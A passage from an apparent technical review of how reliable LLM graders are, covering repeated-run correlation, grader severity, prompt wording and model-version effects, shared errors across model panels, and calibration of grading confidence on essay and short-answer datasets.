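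Error rates against a known answer are more useful here than repeatability. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was certain. On the 180 with usable output, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly accepted 10.4% of the missing points and wrongly rejected 0.1% of those present. That gives a $J$ of about 0.9, in the range where Zhang and Martinez could separate right from wrong well. The errors were concentrated, with 5 of 130 checklist lines accounting for 25 of the 85 errors. Zhu scored each answer once, so the correlation between repeated draws remains unknown, but errors that cluster on particular lines might recur on every run.

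Anyone measuring the correlation should first check that each repeated score comes from a new run. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that an inference service had returned stored copies of its earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats. Anand detected the copies from the response identifiers, without which the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

### More than two grades

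Zhang and Martinez leave rubric scores to future work and name the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution as the natural replacement for the beta-binomial. As in the beta-binomial, each answer has its own score distribution, which varies around the grader's average distribution for that answer's correct grade. Each of these averages is a row of the Dawid-Skene error matrix.

The ten draws from the earlier rubric example, one 1, seven 2s and two 3s, show how much the correlation matters. Suppose the correct grade is either 2 or 3, with equal probability. When it is 2, the grader gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 with average probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. When it is 3, the probabilities are 5%, 35% and 60%. With independent draws, the odds in favour of 2 are $2 \times 2^7 \times (1/3)^2 = 28$ to 1, a probability of 97%. With a correlation of 0.8, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, because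 the seven 2s together count for little more than a single 2 and the two 3s nearly cancel the evidence for a grade of 2.

This extension ignores the order of the grades and needs many parameters. With five levels, the error matrix has 25 entries. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, instead uses an ordered model in which each judge has four cutpoints and a parameter for how sharply its scores respond to quality. On random subsets of 50 news summaries, the resulting scores had an average rank correlation of 0.550 with human ratings, compared with 0.529 for Dawid-Skene and 0.526 for a plain average. The judges were five different models that scored each item once, and the ordered model assumes their scores are independent given the item's quality. Ten draws from one grader would violate that assumption badly, and the model's estimate of quality would reflect whatever the draws have in common, including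 the grader's mistakes.

For marks on a long scale, repeated scores of an answer share the grader's bias on that answer. Suppose that, among answers with the same correct grade $g$, this bias has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and single scores have variance $\sigma^2$ around the long-run average. Then the correlation between scores is $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, and the average of $n$ scores differs from $g$ with variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n$. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the correlation is 0.28. Assuming normal errors and a flat prior on $g$, a 95% interval for the correct grade is the average plus or minus 1.10 marks after ten runs and 0.99 after a hundred, and more runs cannot narrow it below plus or minus 0.98.

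Repeated scores are enough to estimate $\sigma$ but not $\tau$, because the long-run average score varies between answers with both their quality and the grader's misjudgements, and repeated scoring can't separate the two. Estimating $\tau$ requires a set of answers that people have graded.

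## Errors that repeated scoring does not reveal

A grader's bias on an answer comes partly from the model's general tendencies, partly from the exact wording of the prompt, and partly from the version of the model that the provider was running that day. These stay the same when someone reruns the prompt, so they add nothing to the spread of the scores. A study has to vary them to measure their effects.

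### Facets of a grade

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, deals with this problem. In this theory, a "facet" is any condition that a study allows to vary, such as the rater, the task or the day. By varying several facets at once, researchers can estimate how much variance each one contributes. They can then predict how reliable the scores would be under a different arrangement, such as two raters instead of one.

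Suppose model $m$ scores answer $a$ on run $r$ with prompt wording $w$. Leaving out some smaller interactions, the score is

$$y_{amwr} = \mu + A_a + M_m + W_w + (AM)_{am} + (AW)_{aw} + \varepsilon_{amwr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $A_a$ is the effect of the answer itself, averaged over all models and wordings. $M_m$ is the model's severity, $W_w$ is the general effect of the wording, and $\varepsilon$ is the randomness of the run. The term $(AM)_{am}$ is the model's particular misjudgement of this answer, and $(AW)_{aw}$ is the effect of the wording on this answer in particular. If a school uses one model and one wording and averages $n$ runs, the variance of the error is

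$$\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_W + \sigma^2_{AM} + \sigma^2_{AW} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}.$$

More runs shrink only the last term, and the spread among runs estimates only $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$. The formula also has no separate term for an error that every model makes under every wording, so that error is included in $A_a$ as if it were a property of the answer.

| Source of variation | What a study has to vary to measure it |
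|---|---|
| Randomness within a run | Runs of the same prompt |
| Wording of the instructions | Paraphrases, with the same model and answers |
| Order and layout of the rubric | The order of the criteria, or the number of criteria per call |
| Model version | Old and new versions on the same answers |
| Model family | Models from several developers |
| Errors common to all LLM graders | Nothing about the grader: this takes human grades or answers with known grades |

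Zhu points out that using one grader with one prompt gives no variance component for the grader, so no statistic calculated from its verdicts alone can isolate the grader's reliability. KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, mostly reflects differences among the students' answers, even when a team reports it as the grader's reliability. On Zhu's science answers, KR-20 was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the grader's error rate held at 4.72%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

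### Severity

*LLM Judges as Raters* varied several of these facets. Twelve LLMs from four providers graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored every essay. Each model graded each essay at least three times at temperature 0.7. The study was pre-registered, with its hypotheses and decision rules set before data collection began.

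Severity is a grader's systematic tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. On the ENEM essays, Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient model, averaging 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, averaging 189 points below it. The 219-point gap between them averages about 44 points on each of the exam's five criteria, slightly more than one 40-point rubric step. Yet all twelve models had nearly the same correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

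Correlation can't detect how harshly a model grades, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves the correlation unchanged. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correlations of 0.50 and 0.53, so a school that chose between them by correlation wouldn't know how different their marks would be. The difference matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite, which scored 148 points too low on average.

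One weakness of the ENEM reference is that it comes from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked which essay. The 219-point spread compares the models with one another, so it doesn't depend on the reference, but the position of zero does. The ASAP essays are better for comparing models with people. The two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1% of the scale on any of the four sets, while the models' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. All eleven models were harsher than the trained raters on every set.

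Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the models averaged 62 points above the reference for the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 below it for the strongest fifth. Part of this difference is an artefact, because many of the essays with the highest human scores were marked too high by chance, and a second grader would tend to score them lower. To remove the artefact, the study sorted the ASAP essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. The models were still relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones in two of the four sets. The pattern disappeared in another set and reversed in the set of long narrative essays. Adding the same number of points to every grade would therefore not always correct a severe grader.

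### Consistency without accuracy

The study also divided the variance of the ENEM scores into components.

| Source | Share of variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, including its topic | 60.2% | 121 |
| Model's overall severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Model's severity on a topic | 1.0% | 16 |
| Model's judgement of a particular essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Run | 7.8% | 43 |

The randomness of the run accounts for about a fifth of the variance that doesn't come from the essays, and it is the only part that affects self-consistency. The study measures self-consistency over $k$ runs with a dependability coefficient,

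$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/k}.$$

Nine of the twelve models reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. The formula has no term for severity, so a model can deduct 189 points from every essay without lowering its dependability.

To assess accuracy, the study compared the best model's typical error (the root mean squared error) on each ASAP set with the typical difference between the two trained human raters.

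| ASAP set | Best model | Second trained rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

Even the best of eleven models did worse than a second person on three of four sets, and only slightly better on the fourth. The models had only 100 tokens for each reply, too few to reason at length before scoring, so graders that write out their reasons could make different errors.

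### How temperature changes the interval

To find the source of the run-to-run variance, the study had eleven of the models grade 125 essays again at temperature 0. The variance fell by at least 38% in every model and by 100% in one, which gave identical scores every time. The study's original temperature setting of 0.7 had caused that share of the variance. Severity hardly changed, and no model's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1000.

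An interval calculated from this variance also depends on the choice of temperature. At temperature 0.7, a typical model's single scores have a standard deviation of 43 points. If we treat that figure as known, the 95% interval for the model's long-run average after ten runs is plus or minus 27 points. At temperature 0, the interval would shrink to plus or minus 21 points if temperature accounted for 38% of the variance, and to zero if it accounted for all of it. The grades would be no more accurate, and the most severe model would still score nearly 200 points below the reference.

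Interval width is a poor basis for comparing two graders, because the same temperature adds different amounts of variance to different models. A prior for the run-to-run variance estimated from old scores is also valid only for the temperature that produced them. Recent Claude models ignore the user's temperature, so the interval's width depends on the provider's setting. The variance might still help to identify doubtful grades, because when one model at one temperature gives scattered scores to one answer and identical scores to another, there is a real difference in its response to them.

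Temperature had a similar effect on the older, smaller judges in Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which chose the better of two responses. The flip rate is the share of a judge's verdicts on a pair that differ from its most common verdict. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, half of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one pair differed from its most common verdict.

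### Wording, rubric order and model version

Yagubyan also rewrote the judging prompt without changing its meaning and ran each version 20 times on ten pairs of responses. The new wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases across the two judges. Chance may explain some of these changes, since the verdicts on a few pairs were almost evenly split. But running either prompt alone 20 times would not have revealed that the wording mattered.

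*LLM Judges as Raters* reports a similar check with paraphrased rubrics in Portuguese and English. The models' order from most lenient to most severe stayed almost the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56), so the wording of the English rubric partly determined which models counted as severe.

The layout of the rubric also affects scores. When the prompt asked for one overall ENEM score instead of five separate marks, the models' severity shifted by up to 0.8 of a standard deviation, with some becoming harsher and others more lenient. Asking for all five marks in one call also lets a general impression of the essay affect each mark, which examiners call a halo effect. When six cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between the leftover errors on different criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

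There is less evidence on whether the order of the criteria affects scores. In Zhu's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong about the first criterion on the checklist 14.4% of the time, compared with 4.7% for all criteria together. Each question had its own checklist in a fixed order, so the first criteria may have been harder to judge. Shuffling the checklist would separate the effect of order from that of difficulty. Shuffling it on every run would also make any effect of order show up as spread in the repeated scores.

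Zhu proposes a study of prompt wording based on the same idea. It would keep the 210 answers and their checklists, paraphrase the instructions three times, and estimate how much of the variance comes from the wording. Rerunning a fixed prompt can't measure this. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, the grader gave exactly the same scores twice, which produces a reliability of 1 however good or bad the grader is. Zhu then simulated a grader that never varies under one wording but changes when the wording does. The proposed design's estimates of the wording variance averaged 0.177, against a true value of 0.175. Individual estimates were very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.183, because three wordings are a small sample of all possible wordings. Zhu has not run the study on a real grader, so the variance from wording remains unknown for Claude Haiku 4.5.

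Changing the version of a model can have as large an effect as switching to a different model. *LLM Judges as Raters* measured five version changes on the ENEM essays.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

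A school that moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores drop by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. The changes between versions have no consistent direction, even within the Sonnet line. All the models ran on one cloud platform, so part of a change could come from the platform's software rather than the model. Rescoring the same essays with both versions would catch most of these shifts, whatever their cause, without human grades. With 20 essays, this check detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100 essays. The check requires access to the old version, but the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study.

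### Agreement between runs of current graders

How consistent a current grader looks depends on what counts as the grade. In a check in *Into the Unknown*, two judges graded 52 research papers by AI agents four times each. One rubric covered the scientific goals of each project, and another the integrity of the work. The table shows how often all four runs agreed.

| Unit of comparison | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
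|---|---|---|
| Rating on one question about the project's goals | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Rating on one question about integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Overall grade of the paper | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than Astra on single questions but much less consistent on the overall grade. A paper passes a stage only if it passes every relevant question, so one changed rating can change whether it passes. The likely explanation is that Opus's rating changes more often affected whether a paper passed, while Astra's fell more often on papers that were failing for other reasons.

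Yagubyan's older judges had an average flip rate of 13.6%, with averages of 2.9% on 14 of the 29 pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. At these rates, four runs would all agree on roughly 60% of the pairs, about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 on overall grades and well below GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. Newer models can also give different grades on different runs. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on 82 rubric judgments and got the same verdict on 71.

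### When every draw agrees

For most of the 52 papers, GPT-6 Astra's four overall grades were identical. The posterior still allows for a different grade on later runs, as in the earlier example of ten passes out of ten. But the draws provide no evidence about severity, wording or version, and all answers with four passes get the same interval, so a teacher can't use it to decide which of them to check first. Estimating how often the grader is wrong when its grades all agree requires answers with known grades.

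Perplexity's Decider is an extreme case of a grader whose repeated scores do not reveal its disagreement with human raters. It is a decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran it twice on the same items a few minutes apart, it repeated every verdict and probability exactly. But on essays by learners of English, only 47% of its ratings matched the human label. The two trained raters of those essays matched each other 51% of the time, so much of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of the task.

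*Into the Unknown* compared its grades with the opinions of the scientists who had set the research problems. The GPT-6 Astra grader agreed with them on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its stated goal. It agreed on 83% of the major weaknesses that the scientists named and the rubric covered, and 64% of the time on scientific quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method, but the grader rated the paper's treatment of earlier work as substantive, with high confidence. The grader's accuracy depended on how precisely the rubric could state what the scientists wanted, and agreement between runs doesn't measure that precision.

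### Pooling several models

One model's scores don't reveal how severe it is, so an obvious remedy is to use several models. The ENEM variance components give an estimate of the benefit if the twelve models are treated as a sample of possible graders and the target is the score that the average model would give. The average of ten runs of one model has an error with a standard deviation of about 89 points, and increasing the number of runs to a hundred reduces this by only one point. Averaging one run from each of ten models also takes ten calls, but reduces the standard deviation to 31 points.

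On average, the twelve models scored 88 points below the human reference. Adding more models like them would only estimate that low average more precisely, because pooling doesn't remove the errors that models share.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested how often different kinds of grader make the same errors. They compared two decision models, the Decider and TypeSafe's Jev, with three inexpensive LLMs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven public benchmarks with human labels. For the test of shared errors, they used seven sets of essays, dialogues and chatbot replies with ordered rating levels. From each set, they took the 12 wrong ratings about which a decision model was most confident, 84 in all, and counted how often the three LLMs gave the same wrong rating.

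LLMs would sometimes give the same wrong rating even if they erred independently, especially if they all tend to mark low. The baseline was therefore how often each LLM gave that wrong rating to other answers with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | LLM ratings that repeat its confident errors | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

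More expensive LLMs from the same three developers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. The graders' errors were not independent, even though the graders come from different companies and the decision models don't write out any reasoning.

Not all of these "errors" are clear mistakes. Where several people had rated an answer, most of Jev's confident errors were on answers that had divided the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubrics don't state. On the learners' essays, people gave 36% of their ratings at the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three LLMs each gave at most 4% and the Decider gave 11%. A panel made up of Jev and the three LLMs would agree that almost no essay deserved a high mark. If a student's teacher does use the top levels, the panel's marks could be too low whether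 the graders share a misjudgement or don't know the local conventions.

A panel can correct little because its members share errors. Taking the median rating of a decision model and the three LLMs was never significantly more accurate than using the best single grader among them. Sending only a decision model's uncertain ratings to one of the inexpensive LLMs gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. A panel can still protect a school that doesn't know which grader is best or that has picked an unusually severe one. Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, as the earlier estimate that nine judges were worth about two independent votes also suggests.

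### Estimating the biases with a regression

Scores from several graders can do more than produce an average. Dubois and colleagues use a Bayesian regression to estimate how much each grader and each property of the material contributes to a score. It is the ordered logit model described earlier, with the centre of the hidden scale as a sum of terms:

$$\eta = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{author}} + \beta_{\text{question}} + \beta_{\text{grader, question}}.$$

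The grader term is the grader's severity, with negative values for harsh graders. The author term is the quality of the LLM that wrote the answer, and the question term is how easy the question is. The last term is positive when a grader is more generous on a particular question than its general severity would predict. Each term has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which keeps its estimate small unless there is evidence for a large effect.

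With the earlier four-level example's cutpoints of −2, 0 and 2, an answer with $\eta = 1$ gets an average score of 1.95 out of 3. A grader whose severity term is lower by 1 gives the same answer an average of 1.50. The posterior for the difference between the two severity terms shows how certain we can be that one grader is harsher. The same fit also estimates which author is better, adjusting for who graded the answers.

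The model can include extra terms for other suspected biases. A term for each combination of grader and author can show whether a grader favours answers from its own model family. When graders choose between two answers, a term for the difference in length can show whether they prefer longer ones. With many graders, Dubois and colleagues use a hierarchical version in which the human graders' severities come from one normal distribution and the LLM graders' from another. The difference between the two means estimates how much harsher LLMs are than humans on average, and the model can still identify an unusual grader within either group.

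The model can also explain poor agreement. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, was below zero, which normally suggests serious disagreement. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated severity and simulated new scores, alpha was much higher, because the graders had mainly disagreed about how generous to be rather than which answers were better. All their examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover such effects but not how large the effects are in real graders.

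The same regression could include terms for prompt wording and model version, which would make it a Bayesian form of a generalizability study. With only three wordings, the posterior for the wording variance would be wide because three wordings provide little information about it. If each repeated run is a separate row and the regression has no term for the combination of grader and answer, it counts ten identical scores as ten independent pieces of evidence and produces the same false certainty as the binomial mixture. The data must also include scores from at least one human grader for some of the same answers, because otherwise the severity terms only compare the LLMs with one another.

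For an answer that no person has graded, the regression can correct for a grader's average severity but not for its misjudgement of that particular answer. It can only widen the interval to allow for a misjudgement of typical size. In the ENEM scores, the typical size was 59 points, measured against the other LLMs. Even if every model's severity were known exactly and the number of runs were unlimited, a 95% interval for the score the average model would give an essay would be about plus or minus 115 points. An interval for the correct grade would have to be wider, to allow for errors the models share.

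## Whether the uncertainty tracks grading errors

Repeated scores might help flag wrong grades, even though they can't reveal a grader's bias on an answer. If answers with scattered scores get the wrong grade more often than answers with identical scores, a teacher can check the scattered ones first. Testing this requires answers with reference grades and a way to evaluate the uncertainty estimates against those grades.

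### How to score an uncertainty

Most tests turn the uncertainty into a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant to be the probability that the grade is correct. With repeated scores, the confidence is usually the share of scores that match the most common one. A reliability diagram sorts grades into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plots the share of correct grades in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence.

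Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If bin $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of the grades, with average confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|c_k - a_k|.$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct grade and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't use bins. Lower is better for both measures.

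An accuracy-rejection curve tests the ranking of grades by confidence. It shows the accuracy of the remaining grades as people set aside more of the least confident ones. For rubric scores, the average size of the error can replace accuracy.

Suppose three graders each grade 100 answers and get 70 right.

| Grader's confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy without the 30 least confident grades |
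|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.99 for every right grade, 0.95 for every wrong one | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 100% |
| B: 0.70 for every grade | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 70% |
| C: 0.90 for 60 grades (54 right), 0.40 for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 83% |

Grader A ranks its errors perfectly but is badly calibrated, while grader B has the opposite problem. If every grade in a bin has the same confidence, the Brier score is the sum of a penalty for each fault:

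$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (c_k-a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1-a_k).$$

The first sum penalizes miscalibration. The second sum is small when the confidences separate grades that are nearly all right from grades that are nearly all wrong. Grader A's whole score comes from the first sum and grader B's from the second, so the Brier score alone doesn't show which fault a grader has.

ECE can also miss miscalibration when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. Suppose half of a grader's confidences are 0.92 and those grades are all right, while the other half are 0.98 and only 90% of those are right. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1, confidence and accuracy both average 95%, so the ECE is 0. Bins narrow enough to separate the two groups would give 0.08. ECE can also be low for overconfident graders on easy material. A grader that is always certain has an ECE of only 0.02 if it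 is right 98% of the time. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, observed this effect when LLMs picked the better of two responses. The ECE of Llama 70B's stated confidence was 0.045 on an easy benchmark and 0.145 on a harder one.

An accuracy-rejection curve depends on both the grader's overall accuracy and its uncertainty. A grader that is right 95% of the time has a high curve even if its uncertainties are random numbers, so the curve is best used to compare several uncertainty measures on the same grades.

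The test for intervals is coverage, which is how often they contain the human grade. Coverage means little without the interval's width, because an interval that spans the whole scale always contains that grade. Average coverage can also hide failures on individual questions, since 90% could come from full coverage on nine exam questions and none on the tenth.

### Agreement, self-report and token probability

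*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* compared three measures of a model's confidence in its grades, using the same answers for each. Seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters decided whether student answers met a rubric point. The answers came from three datasets: 8,392 long chemistry answers, 10,804 short science answers and 3,559 short electronics answers. For self-reported confidence, the model rated its certainty from 1 to 10 alongside its verdict. For agreement, it graded each answer five times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the majority. Token probability was the probability the model gave to the "yes" or "no" it wrote.

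| Source of confidence | Calls per answer | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1 | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.61 |
| Agreement of five runs | 5 | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.56 |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.61 |

All figures are averages over the models and datasets. Agreement took five times as much computation as self-report and did worse on every measure, mainly because the runs rarely disagreed. All five verdicts matched for 89.5% of answers, which gives a confidence of 100%. Another 6.1% had a four-to-one vote and 4.5% a three-to-two vote. The average confidence was 97%, but the majority verdicts were right only about 74% of the time. That gap of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of the ECE.

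The same lack of disagreement limits the ranking. If we treat votes simply as split or unanimous, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of wrong and right grades with a split vote, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

An AUROC of 0.56 means that split votes were only about 12 percentage points more common among wrong grades than among right ones. Given the overall accuracy and share of splits, that works out to roughly 19% of wrong grades and 7% of right ones. Only about half of the grades with split votes were right, so a split was a real warning. But around four out of five wrong grades had unanimous votes, and a teacher who checked only the splits would have missed them.

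A Bayesian posterior would have looked better calibrated here, partly by luck. With a flat prior, five matching verdicts give a probability of 6/7, or 0.86, that the next one will match too. Using this as the confidence lowers the average from 97% to 84% and cuts the gap to about 0.10. The improvement comes from the prior pulling the estimate towards one half, which happens to help because the grader is overconfident. Fifty matching verdicts would bring the confidence back up to 0.98, and a more realistic prior would also raise it. Two runs disagreed on about 5% of these answers, as in the earlier pooling example, and the prior fitted there gives 0.99 after only five matching verdicts.

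Self-report's advantage in calibration may also be misleading. The study rescaled the ratings from 1–10 to 0–1, so an 8 became 0.78. With an accuracy of 74%, a model that always answered "8" would have an ECE of about 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.5. A low ECE can therefore mean only that the rating a model gives most often is close to its accuracy. Token probability had the worst ECE but ranked errors as well as self-report on average, much like grader A in the table of hypothetical graders. Even the best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B with self-report, had an average AUROC of only 0.67.

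### Whether the comparison holds for other models

Radharapu and colleagues found that neither agreement nor self-report was consistently better. They tested eight LLM judges with ten draws per comparison at temperature 0.7. On pairs of responses that people had compared, Llama 70B had an ECE of 0.121 with self-report and 0.223 with the majority's share of the votes. Qwen 32B did better with the votes, at 0.065, than with self-report, at 0.194. Voting tended to make Llama models overconfident and Qwen models underconfident, in that Qwen's votes split more often than its error rate warranted. On questions with objectively correct answers, self-report was slightly better for Qwen 32B as well.

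They also trained a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts whether a verdict is right from the model's internal activations. On the objective questions, it cut Llama 70B's ECE to 0.025, compared with 0.131 for self-report and 0.202 for votes. On a harder benchmark, the probe was reasonably well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.077, but poor at picking out errors, with an AUROC of only 0.58. A probe also requires access to the model's internals and labelled verdicts, so a school that uses a commercial grader can't train one.

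There are few results for models from late 2026. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measured how well calibrated judges' probabilities were when the judges chose between two responses in a single call. The expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.056 for Claude Haiku, 0.075 for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 0.087 for Claude Opus. The decision model Jev had the lowest ECE, at 0.019. Kev-4B, a small decision model, had an ECE of 0.058, close to Haiku's, but a worse Brier score because it was less accurate.

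These figures are lower than those for the older student graders, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. The figures also come from single calls. No published study appears to report how well agreement across repeated runs is calibrated for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The earlier figures on how often these models repeat a grade don't show this, because calibration also depends on how often the repeated grade is wrong.

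### Which measure of spread ranks errors best

Li and colleagues tested 14 ways to estimate uncertainty from five draws. Fourteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded answers to 14 questions in essay writing, science and mathematics teaching. The rubrics had four or five levels, and each model used three kinds of prompt. Four measures use only the scores: their entropy, the share of the most common score, the gap between the two most common scores, and the number of different scores. The other ten compare the written explanations by counting shared words, measuring similarity of meaning, or testing whether one explanation implies another.

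For each combination of model, question and prompt, the study ranked the measures from 1 to 14 by AUROC. Entropy had the best average rank, 4.71, followed by the share of the most common score at 4.82. The best measure based on the written reasons averaged 6.97 and the worst 9.95. Ranking the measures by how well higher uncertainty matched larger errors gave a similar order.

It is unsurprising that entropy and the share of the most common score give close results. Five draws on a four-level rubric can divide in only six ways, from five matching scores to a 2–1–1–1 split. The share of the most common score separates these into four groups. Entropy also separates 3–2 from 3–1–1 and 2–2–1 from 2–1–1–1, but adds no other distinctions.

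Average ranks also don't show how well the top-ranked measure performs. Entropy could rank first with an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.55. Li and colleagues also didn't test measures that use the distance between scores, such as the posterior standard deviation of the mean score, because they regard the distances between grades as not comparable.

The ranking varied most between questions, less between models and least between prompts. In a closer comparison on two public datasets, measures based on scores did better for the weakest grader, Stable LM 2, while measures based on written reasons did better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash. Li and colleagues attribute this to the quality of Gemini's explanations, and recommend comparing reasons once a grader is accurate enough. That advice is a plausible hypothesis, since the comparison covered only two models. Comparing reasons could also help when votes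 are unanimous, because runs that give the same score can still give different reasons for it.

### Adding information about the answers

Some answers are hard to grade because similar answers deserve different grades, and a grader's scores may not reflect that difficulty. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difficulty from the answers themselves. They had gpt-oss-20b mark 4,562 short science answers as correct or incorrect, and it matched the human labels on 70.4% of them.

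The calibration set was a random 10% of the answers, with their human labels. A text-embedding model turned these answers into lists of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped those with similar meanings. Each new answer was assigned the entropy of the human labels in its nearest cluster. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined this entropy with the answer's length and the grader's self-report, token probability and agreement across runs at different temperatures.

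All the methods in the table had their probabilities adjusted with human labels, so the results aren't comparable with the raw figures in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Largest error in any bin | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.029 | 0.279 | 0.186 |
| Self-report | 0.051 | 0.259 | 0.194 |
| Token probability | 0.096 | 0.221 | 0.218 |
| Combination without cluster entropy | 0.066 | 0.155 | 0.172 |
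| Combination with cluster entropy | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.138 |

Agreement had the lowest ECE after the adjustment, but its worst bin was off by 28 percentage points. The full combination had a slightly higher ECE and a much lower Brier score. The probabilities are for the student's answer being correct. Since 42% of answers were correct, predicting 42% every time would give a Brier score of 0.244. Agreement's score was 0.058 lower than that, and the full combination's was 0.106 lower. With the full combination, setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 70% to about 90% on the rest.

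Cong and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence signals are insufficient on their own. They suggest that token probability did worst because it mainly reflects how firmly the model has settled on a verdict. The improvement from clustering shows that information about the answers can help where the grader's own signals are insufficient, but it requires about 450 human labels on answers from the same pool. The test covered one model and one dataset, and a teacher with a new question would have no labelled clusters to start from.

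### Detecting unanimous errors

Agreement alone cannot distinguish a unanimous wrong grade from a unanimous right one. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) looked for signs that could distinguish the two without human labels. They studied panels of 5 to 17 different LLM judges, rather than repeated runs of one judge, on five benchmarks that included human preferences, factual errors and instruction following. Each judge chose between two options, and the majority choice became the panel's decision.

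For three of the benchmarks, the judges also evaluated the same items under changed conditions, such as with the two responses in the opposite order. Two of the three added a stricter rubric and one that told the judge to check the facts first. Ba and colleagues then fitted a model of each judge's probability $p_{ijc}$ of preferring the first response, for item $i$, judge $j$ and condition $c$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \text{noise}.$$

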